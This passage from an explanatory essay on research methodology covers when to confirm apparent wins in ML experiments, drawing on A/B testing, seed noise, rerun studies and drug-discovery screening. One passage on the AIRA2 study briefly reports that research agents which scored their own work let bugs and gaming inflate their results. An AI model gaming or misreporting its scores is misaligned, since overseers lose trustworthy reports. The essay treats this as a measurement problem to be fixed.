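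More seriously, early decisions can eliminate ideas that start slowly. A lower learning rate, for example, may look worse after a short run and better after a long one. In the 64-idea search, an idea that trails the others by half a noise unit after one unit of training has a 12% chance of reaching the second round, however good it would become later. Running eight seeds at that length would cut the chance to 2%, because the group would measure the misleading early result more precisely.

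Hyperband's longer starting runs help only the few ideas that get them. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes another method, which predicts each run's final performance from its progress so far and stops the runs with the worst predictions. A slow starter can continue if its curve already shows that it is catching up, but no rule based on the early curve can detect a benefit that appears only late in training.

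## The case for confirming little and searching more

All the plans described so far spend part of the budget retesting apparent wins. Many automated research systems skip this step. They make a change, run one experiment, and keep the change if the score improves. *PEAR* (2026), a paper on automated research on industrial search engines, calls this keep-if-better rule common. *Rehearse* (2026) presents it as the standard loop that its own method extends. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a small model's training code, used it too.

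Each confirmatory run uses compute that could have tested a new idea. If adopting a useless change does little harm but missing an improvement does a lot, the group should accept weak evidence and keep searching.

### When a low bar is right

A group that wants the largest total gain should adopt an idea whenever its expected true gain, given its score, is above zero. Statistical significance does not come into it. If true gains follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and the noise has variance σ², the shrinkage formula makes the expected gain positive when

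x > −μσ²/s²

which is the Bayes adoption threshold. If the average idea makes no difference, μ is zero, the threshold is zero, and keep-if-better is exactly right. If the average idea does harm, the bar rises, and it rises further when the noise is large compared with the spread of true gains.

Internet companies face this decision after every A/B test, which compares a new version of a product with the old one on random groups of users. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, estimated the distribution of true effects from eBay's 2016 tests. The average change lowered revenue by 0.02%, and a typical test had a standard error of 0.30%. The best policy was to adopt any change with a measured revenue gain above 0.04%, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.45 instead of the usual 0.05. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) likewise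 found the 0.05 threshold far from optimal for Amazon's supply chain decisions.

In the machine-learning example, the right bar for adopting an idea depends heavily on how much harm the useless ideas do. If they do none, the group should adopt every idea without testing it, since each has a 2% chance of helping. The next table compares three plans that use up to 1,464 runs when each useless idea causes a small true loss. Two plans test 1,464 ideas once each, at the same base rate. The third is the earlier plan of screening 1,000 ideas and giving each apparent win eight more runs. Each plan's gain is the sum of the true effects of all the ideas it adopts, assuming those effects add up.

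| True loss from each useless idea | Gain from keep-if-better | Best cut-off for a single run | Gain with that cut-off | Gain from screening and confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 34σ | 0σ | 34σ | 13σ |
| 0.1σ | −25σ | 1.44σ | 14σ | 13σ |
| 0.5σ | −180σ | 1.90σ | 9σ | 13σ |

Keep-if-better does far better than confirmation in the first row, but in the second it leaves the model worse than it started. The two break even when each useless idea causes a loss of about 0.04σ, an effect that would take thousands of runs to detect in any one idea. At a loss of 0.1σ, testing more ideas once each still roughly matches confirmation if the cut-off is right. At 0.5σ, confirmation does better, and it needs only about 1,200 runs because fewer useless ideas pass the screen.

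Even in the first row, keep-if-better adopts about 710 useless changes to get 27 real ones, and someone has to maintain all that code. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, calculated what costs would justify the 5% rule in one of Netflix's testing programmes. Either each adopted change would have to cost about nine times as much as the average idea's loss, or roughly a year's work for several engineers, or the company would have to count losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Without such costs, the 5% rule could lose nearly 80% of the achievable gain in their simulations. They add that the cost of growing complexity is real but hard to measure.

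Goldberg and Johndrow suggest another reason why companies may be right to keep the 5% rule. Teams often retest variants of a failed idea until one passes. If a team tries ten useless variants, the chance that at least one passes is 40% with a 5% threshold and over 99% with a 45% threshold. An automated researcher can produce variants much faster than a product team, so this objection applies even more strongly to it.

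### When a few ideas carry most of the value

Small tests look best when a handful of ideas are worth much more than all the others. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, study how a company should divide a fixed number of users among tests of its ideas. Suppose that, for large g, the chance of a true gain above g is proportional to g^(−α). A small α means a fat tail, in which very large gains are rare but not negligible. Many small tests beat a few large ones if α is below 3.

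An earlier version of the article, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), explains where the 3 comes from. A test on n users has noise σ/√n. If the company adopts only ideas that score at least five noise units, it will catch nearly every idea whose true gain is above seven. The density of true gains is proportional to g^(−α−1), so the value of testing one idea is

f(n) ∝ ∫ g × g^(−α−1) dg, from 7σ/√n to infinity, ∝ n^((α−1)/2)

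If the company divides N users equally among I ideas, each test gets N/I users and the total value is

I × f(N/I) ∝ N^((α−1)/2) × I^((3−α)/2)

When α is below 3, the exponent on I is positive, so testing more ideas raises the total gain even though each test gets noisier. Doubling the number of ideas on the same budget raises the total gain by 41% when α = 2 and lowers it by 29% when α = 4. The approximation holds for small tests, and the full theorem also assumes that the average idea is harmful.

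The 2018 version estimates α from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, which averaged about 20 million users each. For a measure of how often users found what they wanted, α was 1.15. A test with 1 million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million, and testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gain by 18%. But for two measures of long-term engagement, α was close to 4, which favours large tests, so the best design for the same product depends on which measure the company wants to improve. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing figures elsewhere, although Goldberg and Johndrow's eBay data also had a fat tail, with a coefficient of 2.31.

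Technical faults can make the distribution of gains look fat-tailed, because a few broken experiments produce huge false gains. The Bing analysis therefore left out every experiment with signs of trouble. A training group that estimated its own tail would likewise have to exclude runs affected by leaked test questions or scoring bugs.

Fat tails are a poor argument for keep-if-better. In this model, the company runs many crude tests and adopts only outstanding results, and the adoption threshold, measured in noise units, rises as the tests get smaller. The model also has only one round of tests, so it does not compare adopting the few outliers immediately with retesting them first, which would take little extra testing. It supports short screening runs more than it supports skipping confirmation.

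Small tests can also be the better choice without fat tails. Sudijono and colleagues found that when gains are normally distributed, the value of a test grows faster than its size at first and more slowly later. The value per user therefore peaks at some size, and a company with plenty of ideas should run all its tests at that size. For one Netflix programme, this meant running orders of magnitude more tests, each much smaller than the current tests of several million users.

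For a training group, the best number of runs per idea depends on how bad the average idea is. If true gains have a mean of −0.1σ and a spread of 0.5σ, the formula gives an optimum of one run per idea. If the mean is −0.5σ with the same spread, the optimum is four runs per idea, which yields about three times as much gain per run as testing each idea once.

### Keep-if-better against stricter rules

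Hu and Tang also used their self-rewriting language models to compare acceptance rules over whole runs. They fixed the design and hypotheses in advance. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction and lasted 20 generations, with four rewrites in each. In each generation, they applied an acceptance rule to the scores on a fixed set of selection questions to decide whether the best rewrite should replace the current instruction. They measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

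With 16 selection questions, the best rewrite was adopted under keep-if-better if it beat the current instruction by any margin. Under select-then-confirm, the best rewrite was chosen on eight questions and adopted only if it also beat the current instruction on the other eight. A third rule required a significant result at the 5% level, so even a rewrite that lost no questions had to win at least five. The table shows the final gains in held-out accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over eight runs each, for the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

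| Task and model | Keep-if-better | Select-then-confirm | Significance test | Keep-if-better with 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, 1.5B | 13.7 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 24.2 |
| Sorting questions by type, 7B | 14.0 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 20.4 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages, 1.5B | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| School mathematics, 1.5B | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better on average. The standard error was 1.2 points, so the difference is not significant, and the data are compatible with a loss of 4 points to a gain of 1. The significance test lost 7 and 12 points on the question-sorting task. A Bayes threshold based on an earlier pilot ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better, with a standard error of 1.1.

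The stricter rules blocked harmful rewrites, but they blocked more good ones. Over 32 runs, keep-if-better adopted 69 rewrites, 19 of which lowered held-out accuracy. Select-then-confirm adopted 31, 5 of them harmful. The significance test adopted 3, none of them harmful.

This was a hard test for confirmation because select-then-confirm had to split the same 16 questions in half, which made both the choice and the check noisier. It also used the same halves in every generation. The study's closest equivalent to higher-powered confirmation is the larger selection set, which raised the gains on question sorting by 10.5 and 6.4 points but made no clear difference on the other two tasks. It took 16 times as many evaluations, and the study did not test whether using them on extra rewrites would have achieved more.

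Keep-if-better may also be stricter than it looks. Most rewrites after the first generation were harmful, so the Bayes threshold should have been well above zero. For later rewrites by the smaller model on question sorting, the pilot estimated a mean effect of −9.4 points and a spread of 7.1. If the measured difference has a variance of 0.1 per question, within the range Hu and Tang report, the formula gives a threshold of about 12 points with 16 questions and 0.7 points with 256. On fresh questions, a single keep-if-better decision with 16 questions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points, and the pilot-based threshold did 0.77 points better than keep-if-better.

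In full runs, however, the loop reused the same questions across generations, so an instruction that scored well by luck kept its inflated score. This can stall the search, as a lucky champion can, but it also keeps the loop from adopting harmful rewrites. In a small trial with three runs per version, drawing new questions each generation doubled the number of rewrites adopted and cut the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points.

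The case for keep-if-better was weaker when the starting instruction was already good. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction for sorting questions, and only 5% of the model's rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace. With 16 selection questions, the loop's reported gain was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points (standard error 2.7). With 256 questions, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so the comparison is exploratory. A training recipe that researchers have tuned for years is probably closer to this competent instruction than to a one-sentence prompt.

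### Smaller tests in exchange for more search

GEPA is a prompt optimizer that asks a model to reflect on failures and write better prompts. It keeps a pool of prompts and returns the one with the best validation score. Its budget is a fixed number of evaluations, so a smaller validation set leaves more of the budget for new prompts. Hu and Tang ran it with three validation set sizes and stopped each run at 2,250 evaluations. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

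| Validation questions | Prompts in the pool | Question sorting: reported gain | Question sorting: held-out gain | Bank messages: reported gain | Bank messages: held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The smallest validation set let GEPA search ten times as many prompts as the largest, and the held-out gains were not detectably smaller. This is good evidence that GEPA can choose well with very noisy scores, but weaker evidence for searching more, because the extra prompts did not detectably increase the gains either. GEPA also tries each new prompt on a small batch of training questions before the full validation, so it was already doing some screening.

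Another optimizer, MIPROv2, gave the opposite result. It searches among a fixed list of proposed instructions, so it cannot use the compute saved by a smaller validation set to generate new ones. On question sorting, it gained 11.4 points with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set did better in all five runs. Testing less helps only if the system can use the saved compute to try new candidates.

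### Choosing well and knowing how much was gained

The GEPA runs show the difference between two purposes of confirmation, choosing well and measuring how much the choice gained. With 16 validation questions, GEPA chose a question-sorting prompt about as good as the one it found with 256, but the gain measured by its own score was more than twice the true gain. In the keep-if-better loops, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

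A group that uses confirmation runs to choose what to adopt has to confirm every candidate it might adopt, but to report a result it only has to confirm the starting point and the final version, once, on data that the search didn't use. He and colleagues point out that most automated research systems use the same score to guide the search and to certify its result.

Hu and Tang tested a separate audit, in which they scored the original and current instructions after 19 generations on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection questions uses on its candidates. It reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points and eliminated the average overstatement of 10.8 points. Relying on the loop's own score with 64 selection questions instead would have left a typical error of 9.0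 points and taken 3,840 extra evaluations.

An error of 5.7 points is still large, since the average true gain was 6.2. Doubling the audit to 128 questions reduced the error to 4.4 points. Measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take several hundred questions. But even a rough audit can show that a search has stalled. On the bank messages, the keep-if-better loops with 16 questions raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

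Accurate measurement also matters during the search if an agent draws lessons from past results. On a live search engine, shifts in traffic can make a useless change look good for a while. *PEAR* argues that a system must compare several experiments to tell lasting gains from temporary ones before building on them.

Hu and Tang studied prompts rather than training runs. Testing a prompt on more questions takes little compute, while another training seed takes a whole run, which is a reason for training groups to confirm less. But each prompt rewrite replaces the entire instruction, so a later rewrite can discard an earlier mistake. Useless changes to training code tend to stay and accumulate, which is a reason to confirm more.

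A training group could still audit its total gain by running its original recipe and its final one with eight fresh seeds each. These 16 runs would use about 1% of the budget in the machine-learning example and would measure the gain with a standard error of 0.5σ. The audit would not show which of the adopted changes had produced the gain.

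## How often wins in cheap training runs survive a rerun

A group that skips confirmation assumes that most of its apparent wins are real. If nine in ten would win again at the same model size, retesting them all would waste most of the compute it took, but if only one in ten would, adopting them without retesting would fill the recipe with useless changes. The gains measured in Hu and Tang's prompt-rewriting loops were overstated, but those loops involved no training runs, which have noise of their own.

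### Noise floors and claimed gains

In the blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Giles Thomas describes testing eight changes to a 163-million-parameter language model, with one run each. Six lowered the loss (the model's average prediction error on test text) by between 0.013 and 0.09. He then trained the unchanged baseline with two new seeds and got losses 0.018 and 0.038 lower than before, so the original baseline run had been unlucky. Compared with the average of all three baseline runs, two of the six changes made the model slightly worse, and the gain from a third shrank from 0.023 to 0.004.

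Other groups have measured the noise floor with more runs. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) each report five runs of one recipe with different seeds. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, cites a measurement with four. An acceptance rule in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) gives another estimate. A recipe passes if its average loss over eight runs is at least 0.00141 below the target, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 attempts. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss between runs, that implies 0.00141 = 3.09 × σ/√8, so σ is about 0.0013.

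The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With one run per recipe, a new recipe therefore has to gain 1.645 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.33σ to pass a 5% test.

| Model size (parameters) | Source | Noise floor (loss) | Gain needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | *Three-Phase Transformer* | 0.0033 | 0.008 |
| 50 million | *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 0.0027 | 0.006 |
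| 124 million | Prime Intellect | 0.0013 | 0.003 |
| 134 million | *SPICE* | Up to 0.011 | Up to 0.026 |
| 163 million | *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| 300 million | *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 0.0082 | 0.019 |

Thomas gives the noise floor as 0.0155 because he divides by n instead of n − 1. With only three runs, both figures are rough estimates.

Large improvements easily meet these thresholds, but refinements to a good recipe often do not. The improvements that Gao and colleagues' agents accepted averaged only about one noise unit.

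Groups also cannot safely reuse a noise floor measured on someone else's setup. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, trained a small language model on one machine and found a noise floor of 0.038 bits per byte, more than 50 times the figure for Gao and colleagues' agents. For individual recipes, it ranged from 0.011 to 0.112. A change that only renamed a variable beat a fresh baseline run in 8 of 20 attempts, close to the half expected by chance. In their simulation of a stream of submissions, the measured gains of the accepted changes totaled 2.2 times the true gains.

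Published error bars often cover only the sampling of test questions and leave out the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, that variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling error. Until then, the team had compared recipes as if a repeat run would give exactly the same score.

Limited compute is the usual reason for relying on one seed. *SPICE* used its compute to tune hyperparameters instead of repeating runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the noise with less compute, using the spread of scores across the last few checkpoints of a single run. This may miss luck that affects the whole run, such as a poor set of starting weights. A single run can also make a recipe look worse than it is, as in *Three-Phase Transformer*, where the headline run turned out to be the worst of five.

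### Agents that measured the noise themselves

Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested how 18 models handle this problem when they do research on their own. Each agent edited the training script of the 124-million-parameter model and tried to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. The baseline needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry had a claimed result of 2,600. Across 153 attempts, some lasting up to eight days on eight GPUs, the best result was 2,726 steps, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

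The agents could screen ideas with single runs but needed eight runs to claim a record. Their instructions included a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself, and most of these attempts ranked near the top. The stronger models reran borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their noise estimate justified it. Weaker models gave up on whole families of ideas after one seed.

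The most successful agents chose to use compute for confirmation, mainly when results were close, even though nothing required them to. This does not prove that measuring noise caused their better results, since stronger models probably did many other things better too.

A real win can also stop being useful when the recipe changes. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalization step had made them unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had already explored under an older recipe. Rerunning the old recipe would have confirmed that Kimi K3's two mechanisms helped, but it would not have revealed the gain from Claude Opus 5's retuning.

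### Comparing two recipes on the same seed

In 42 attempts, the agents noticed that rerunning a recipe with the same seed gave a slightly different loss, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several models began comparing recipes on a shared seed. That let them detect smaller differences with the same number of runs.

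Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, gives the reason. If X is the new recipe's score and Y the baseline's, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose both scores have variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ. The covariance is then ρσ², and

Var(X − Y) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Luck that affects both recipes equally cancels out when the group subtracts one score from the other.

| Correlation between the two runs | Noise in one comparison | Pairs needed to match eight unpaired comparisons |
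|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41σ | 8 |
| 0.25 | 1.22σ | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 1 |

If the group already knows the baseline's average precisely, an unpaired comparison has noise of only σ, and simple pairing reduces the noise only when ρ is above 0.5. The group can do better by subtracting only ρ times the baseline's deviation from its average on the same seed. The noise is then σ√(1 − ρ²), which is never more than σ.

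The size of ρ in practice is uncertain. Rerunning one recipe on the same seed shows only that its result is reproducible, and a different recipe may respond to that seed differently. When Thomas kept the starting weights fixed and varied only the later randomness, the noise fell from 0.019 to 0.011. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixing the starting weights lowered it only from 0.0082 to 0.0072. This smaller drop fits earlier findings that a small disturbance during training can cause most of the variation in the final loss. A change to the recipe is such a disturbance. Neither comparison is precise, because each estimate comes from only three to five runs.

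*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) allows a more direct estimate, because its six recipes were each trained for 2, 5 and 10 minutes with the same five seeds. The seeds' average effects accounted for 0.44% of the total variance, and the remaining noise accounted for 1.18%. After allowing for the number of seeds and runs, this implies a correlation of about 0.2 between runs that share a seed, so sharing seeds would save about a fifth of the runs. The calculation assumes that the recipes were equally noisy, which they were not.

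Pairing also does not remove the need for several seeds. Du trained image and text classifiers with and without small changes such as label smoothing, using three shared seeds. He accepted a gain only if a bootstrap confidence interval was above zero and a sign-flip test gave p < 0.05. The sign-flip test calculates how often an average gain this large would occur if each seed's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

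The test accepted none of the six changes, although their average gains ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. It could not have accepted any, because three differences have only 2³ = 8 possible patterns of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/8 = 0.25, however large the gain. Du suggests that five seeds would give reasonable power, but the smallest two-sided p-value would still be 2/32 = 0.06. The test needs at least six seeds to accept a change, or five if it is one-sided.

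### What happened to the winners

Chavarro Polania's main experiment tested five settings of a small language model's training recipe: depth, width, learning rate, batch size and the length of the warmdown, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. Each setting had a low and a high value. He ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that every setting was high in eight runs and low in the other eight. The estimate of each effect therefore uses all 16 runs. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run's result, the noise in each estimate is √(σ²/8 + σ²/8) = 0.5σ, compared with 1.41σ for a single pair of runs.

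He then repeated the 16 combinations with five seeds each, for both 5 and 10 minutes of training. Four of the five effects held up. At 10 minutes, the larger batch worsened the score by 0.035 bits per byte and the higher learning rate improved it by 0.0045. The best combination was still the best at both lengths but lost its lead in longer training.

The warmdown effect did not hold up in the longer reruns. It was 0.045 in the original two-minute screen but −0.0013 in the ten-minute reruns, with a 95% interval from −0.0052 to 0.0026. The first result may not have been a fluke, since the difference in run length could also explain the drop. The batch-size effect also shrank by four-fifths between two and ten minutes, and the full two-minute screen was not repeated with new seeds.

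In another set of reruns, with the batch size fixed and the same seed throughout, the warmdown effect at ten minutes was −0.0028, and its interval excluded zero. Those repeats gave a precise estimate for that one seed, but the effect could differ with other seeds.

Published improvements to reasoning models have a worse record. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Many of the original gains were on AIME'24, a 30-question mathematics test where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores on such small tests varied by 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. The team used ten evaluation seeds on the smallest tests and three on the others.

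Eight of the retested models were attempts to improve the accuracy of versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, small models that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers. Five showed no significant improvement. Two showed modest gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues thought had not carried over to a newer test, and one, DeepScaleR, improved robustly. Hochlehnert and colleagues may have underrated FastCuRL, one of the two with modest gains. Its average score was higher than the starting model's on all six benchmarks, and 4.1 points higher on one where scores varied by less than a point. A fair count is therefore one to three real improvements out of eight.

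Reinforcement learning worked much better on base models, which had not received this earlier reasoning training. On one 500-question test, it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 64% to at least 76%. Large gains like this on weaker starting models survived retesting, but most of the small gains on stronger models disappeared. All of these retests reused the original trained models, so they could not show whether a method had benefited from one lucky training run.

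In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for bonus rewards that help an agent learn to solve small grid-world puzzles, such as a reward for picking up an object. He ran an adaptive search, CMA-ES, which generated new candidates near its previous best ones, and a second search that drew candidates at random. Each search tested 120 candidates on two tasks with three seeds per task. Metoyer then trained new agents with the top three candidates from each search, using ten fresh seeds per task. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over all of training.

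| Search method | Search score | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| Adaptive | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| Adaptive | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

The adaptive finalists had all ranked above the random ones, but rerunning them with fresh seeds reversed that order. Metoyer suggests the winner's curse as one explanation for the falls but notes that it does not predict the rises. The new seeds may have suited some rewards better than others, and differences between the computers' processors added noise. He tested none of these explanations. Two of the three adaptive finalists came from the same batch of ten candidates, all run on the same seeds, so their falls are not independent evidence.

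On a third set of 20 fresh seeds per task, the selected adaptive reward averaged 0.593, almost the same as on its first retest, while the selected random one fell from 0.632 to 0.581. The two rewards were probably about equally good. Both still did far better than training without a bonus, which averaged 0.14. The search had therefore found real improvements, but its scores were not enough to tell which reward was better.

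Unreliable scoring can also make real progress look like overfitting. Earlier research agents did worse on hidden tests the longer they searched, and researchers concluded that the agents were overfitting to their validation data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this decline in machine-learning competitions when agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. They then fixed the data split, hid the answers and scored every solution outside the agent's control.

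Under the new scoring, the decline disappeared, and the agents' average percentile rank was 13 to 15 points higher after 24 hours and 18 to 20 points higher after 72, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Choosing the final solution on data the search had never used made little further difference, which is good evidence against overfitting as the main cause. But the new scoring also stopped bugs and gaming from producing false scores, so the gain is not all due to random noise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that real overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

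### The base rate these results imply

The share of wins that survive depends on both the base rate and the test. If S is that share, rearranging the false discovery formula gives

p = αS / [αS + power × (1 − S)]

The next table applies this to the reasoning models (one to three survivors in eight) and to the five training settings (four in five). It assumes true gains of 1.5σ and one run per recipe.

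| Share of wins that survive | Base rate if the group keeps any gain | Base rate with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 8% | 2% |
| 3 in 8 | 26% | 10% |
| 4 in 5 | 70% | 42% |

The last row is a poor guide to ordinary research ideas, because Chavarro Polania made large changes to settings that researchers already expected to matter. For small changes to a well-tuned recipe, a base rate of about 10% is a reasonable guess, and anything from 2% to 25% is plausible. The uncertainty is large because even three survivors out of eight are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from 9% to 76%, and because published results are not a random sample of the ideas researchers try.

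If 10% of the changes tested really help, 16% of wins would be real if the group kept any gain, and 38% if it used the 5% threshold. Confirmatory runs are therefore useful for wins of this size, but mostly wasted on very large gains, because a useless change would show a gain of five noise units only about twice in 10,000 comparisons.

### Rerunning a random sample

A group could measure the base rate directly by publishing a complete log of its screening runs and rerunning a random sample of both wins and losses. If w is the share of ideas that won, S the share of wins that are real and L the share of losses that are real improvements, then

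base rate = w × S + (1 − w) × L

The losing ideas matter because there are usually so many of them. If 8% of ideas win, 40% of the wins are real and 5% of the losing ideas are real improvements, the base rate of real improvements is 3.2% + 4.6% = 7.8%. More than half of the real improvements would be among the ideas the group had discarded.

Rerunning a sample of 100 wins would be enough to estimate the share that survive to within about 10 percentage points. Rerunning those wins and 100 losses with eight fresh seeds each would take 1,600 runs, or about 133 GPU-hours if each run takes five minutes on one GPU.

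Few research systems publish enough for outsiders to measure how often their wins survive a rerun. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Prime Intellect has published its agents' full records, which would be a good place to start. The reruns in those records are not a random sample, because the agents chose which results to repeat.

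## Whether gains in small runs carry over to large ones

Rerunning a successful change with new seeds can show that the gain is real at the model size where the group found it. But a training group usually screens on small models to improve a large one, and a change that reliably helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Only runs closer to the final size can test for that, and each may take as much compute as dozens or thousands of screening runs.

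### What a better screening test is worth

Let s be the standard deviation of the ideas' true gains at the large scale, and ρ the correlation between an idea's small-scale score and its true large-scale gain. If both are normally distributed and the average gain is zero, an idea that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected large-scale gain of ρ × s × z. The best of N ideas scores M standard deviations above average, where M is again the expected maximum of N normal draws, so

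expected true gain of the winner = ρ × s × M

M grows very slowly with N. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas has an expected gain of 0.5 × 3.24 × s = 1.62s. Raising the correlation to 0.6 increases the expected gain to 1.94s. To match that with the correlation still at 0.5, the group would need M = 3.89, which means screening about 11,700 ideas, or roughly twelve times as many.

A more accurate test usually takes more compute, so the group can test fewer ideas with it. The last column below shows how much compute a test can take, relative to a test with a correlation of 0.5, before the group would do better with the less accurate test.

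| Correlation | Expected gain of the best of 1,000 ideas | Ideas needed for a gain of 1.62s | Break-even compute per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62s | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.94s | 175 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.27s | 59 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 2.92s | 17 | 58 |

Extra seeds improve the correlation only up to a limit. If the true small-scale gains have standard deviation s₀ and correlation ρ_T with the true large-scale gains, then r runs per idea give

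ρ = ρ_T × √[s₀² / (s₀² + σ²/r)]

The square root approaches 1 as r grows, so ρ approaches ρ_T but never exceeds it. With s₀ = σ and ρ_T = 0.5, one run per idea gives a correlation of 0.35, and eight runs give 0.47.

Large confirmatory runs can overcome this limit. Suppose the group screens 1,000 ideas with a correlation of 0.5, tests the best ten at full size, and measures those gains exactly. The best of the ten has an expected gain of about 2.7s, compared with 1.62s for the top-scoring idea in the screen. The group would have to screen more than ten million ideas to reach 2.7s by small-scale screening alone.

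### The argument in drug research

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, made this argument about drug discovery. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening had become far cheaper and faster. They define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its scores and the outcome that matters.

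Their model calculates what share of the candidates that pass a screen are good enough to succeed in people. It does not use the best-of-N formula. The next table applies the model to a library in which 1% of compounds are good enough.

| Correlation | Share of picks that are good, taking the top 1 in 1,000 | Share of picks that are good, taking the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
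| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

A company that needs a fixed number of candidates has to screen ten times as many compounds to use the stricter cut-off. The extra screening helps about as much as raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 if the correlation starts at 0.5, but hardly helps at all if it is 0.2. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many compounds.

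Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes a tenth. A single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and with one another, find one for every 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pick are bad. Adding a second test can make the picks worse if it agrees closely with the first but predicts the outcome poorly. A training group could make this mistake by adding a second small-scale benchmark that resembles the first.

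The main objection, raised by the paper's reviewers, is that a company may have no way to know a test's predictive validity in advance. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates will be educated guesses at best. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a later article by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, explains that direct measurement is rarely possible because compounds that fail the early tests never reach human trials, so nobody learns how many would have worked. They reply that even a rough assessment is worth making when so much depends on the answer.

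Their historical explanation is also hard to test. They suggest that the best disease models led to good drugs and then fell out of use, leaving researchers with the worse ones. Their example is models of stomach acid secretion, which led to safe and effective drugs. The later article adds a suspicion that companies sometimes chose faster, cheaper tests without noticing they were less predictive. In antibacterial research, tests of a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against isolated targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. This fits the theory, but the earlier researchers may also have had easier drugs left to find.

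Scannell now applies the argument to AI. According to Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis*, some early AI drug companies automated unpredictive tests and so produced false positives faster.

Training groups can train a large model to measure how well an idea that failed screening works at scale, whereas drug companies usually cannot make the equivalent measurement for rejected drugs. Several studies have compared the same ideas at small and large model sizes.

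### Data recipes

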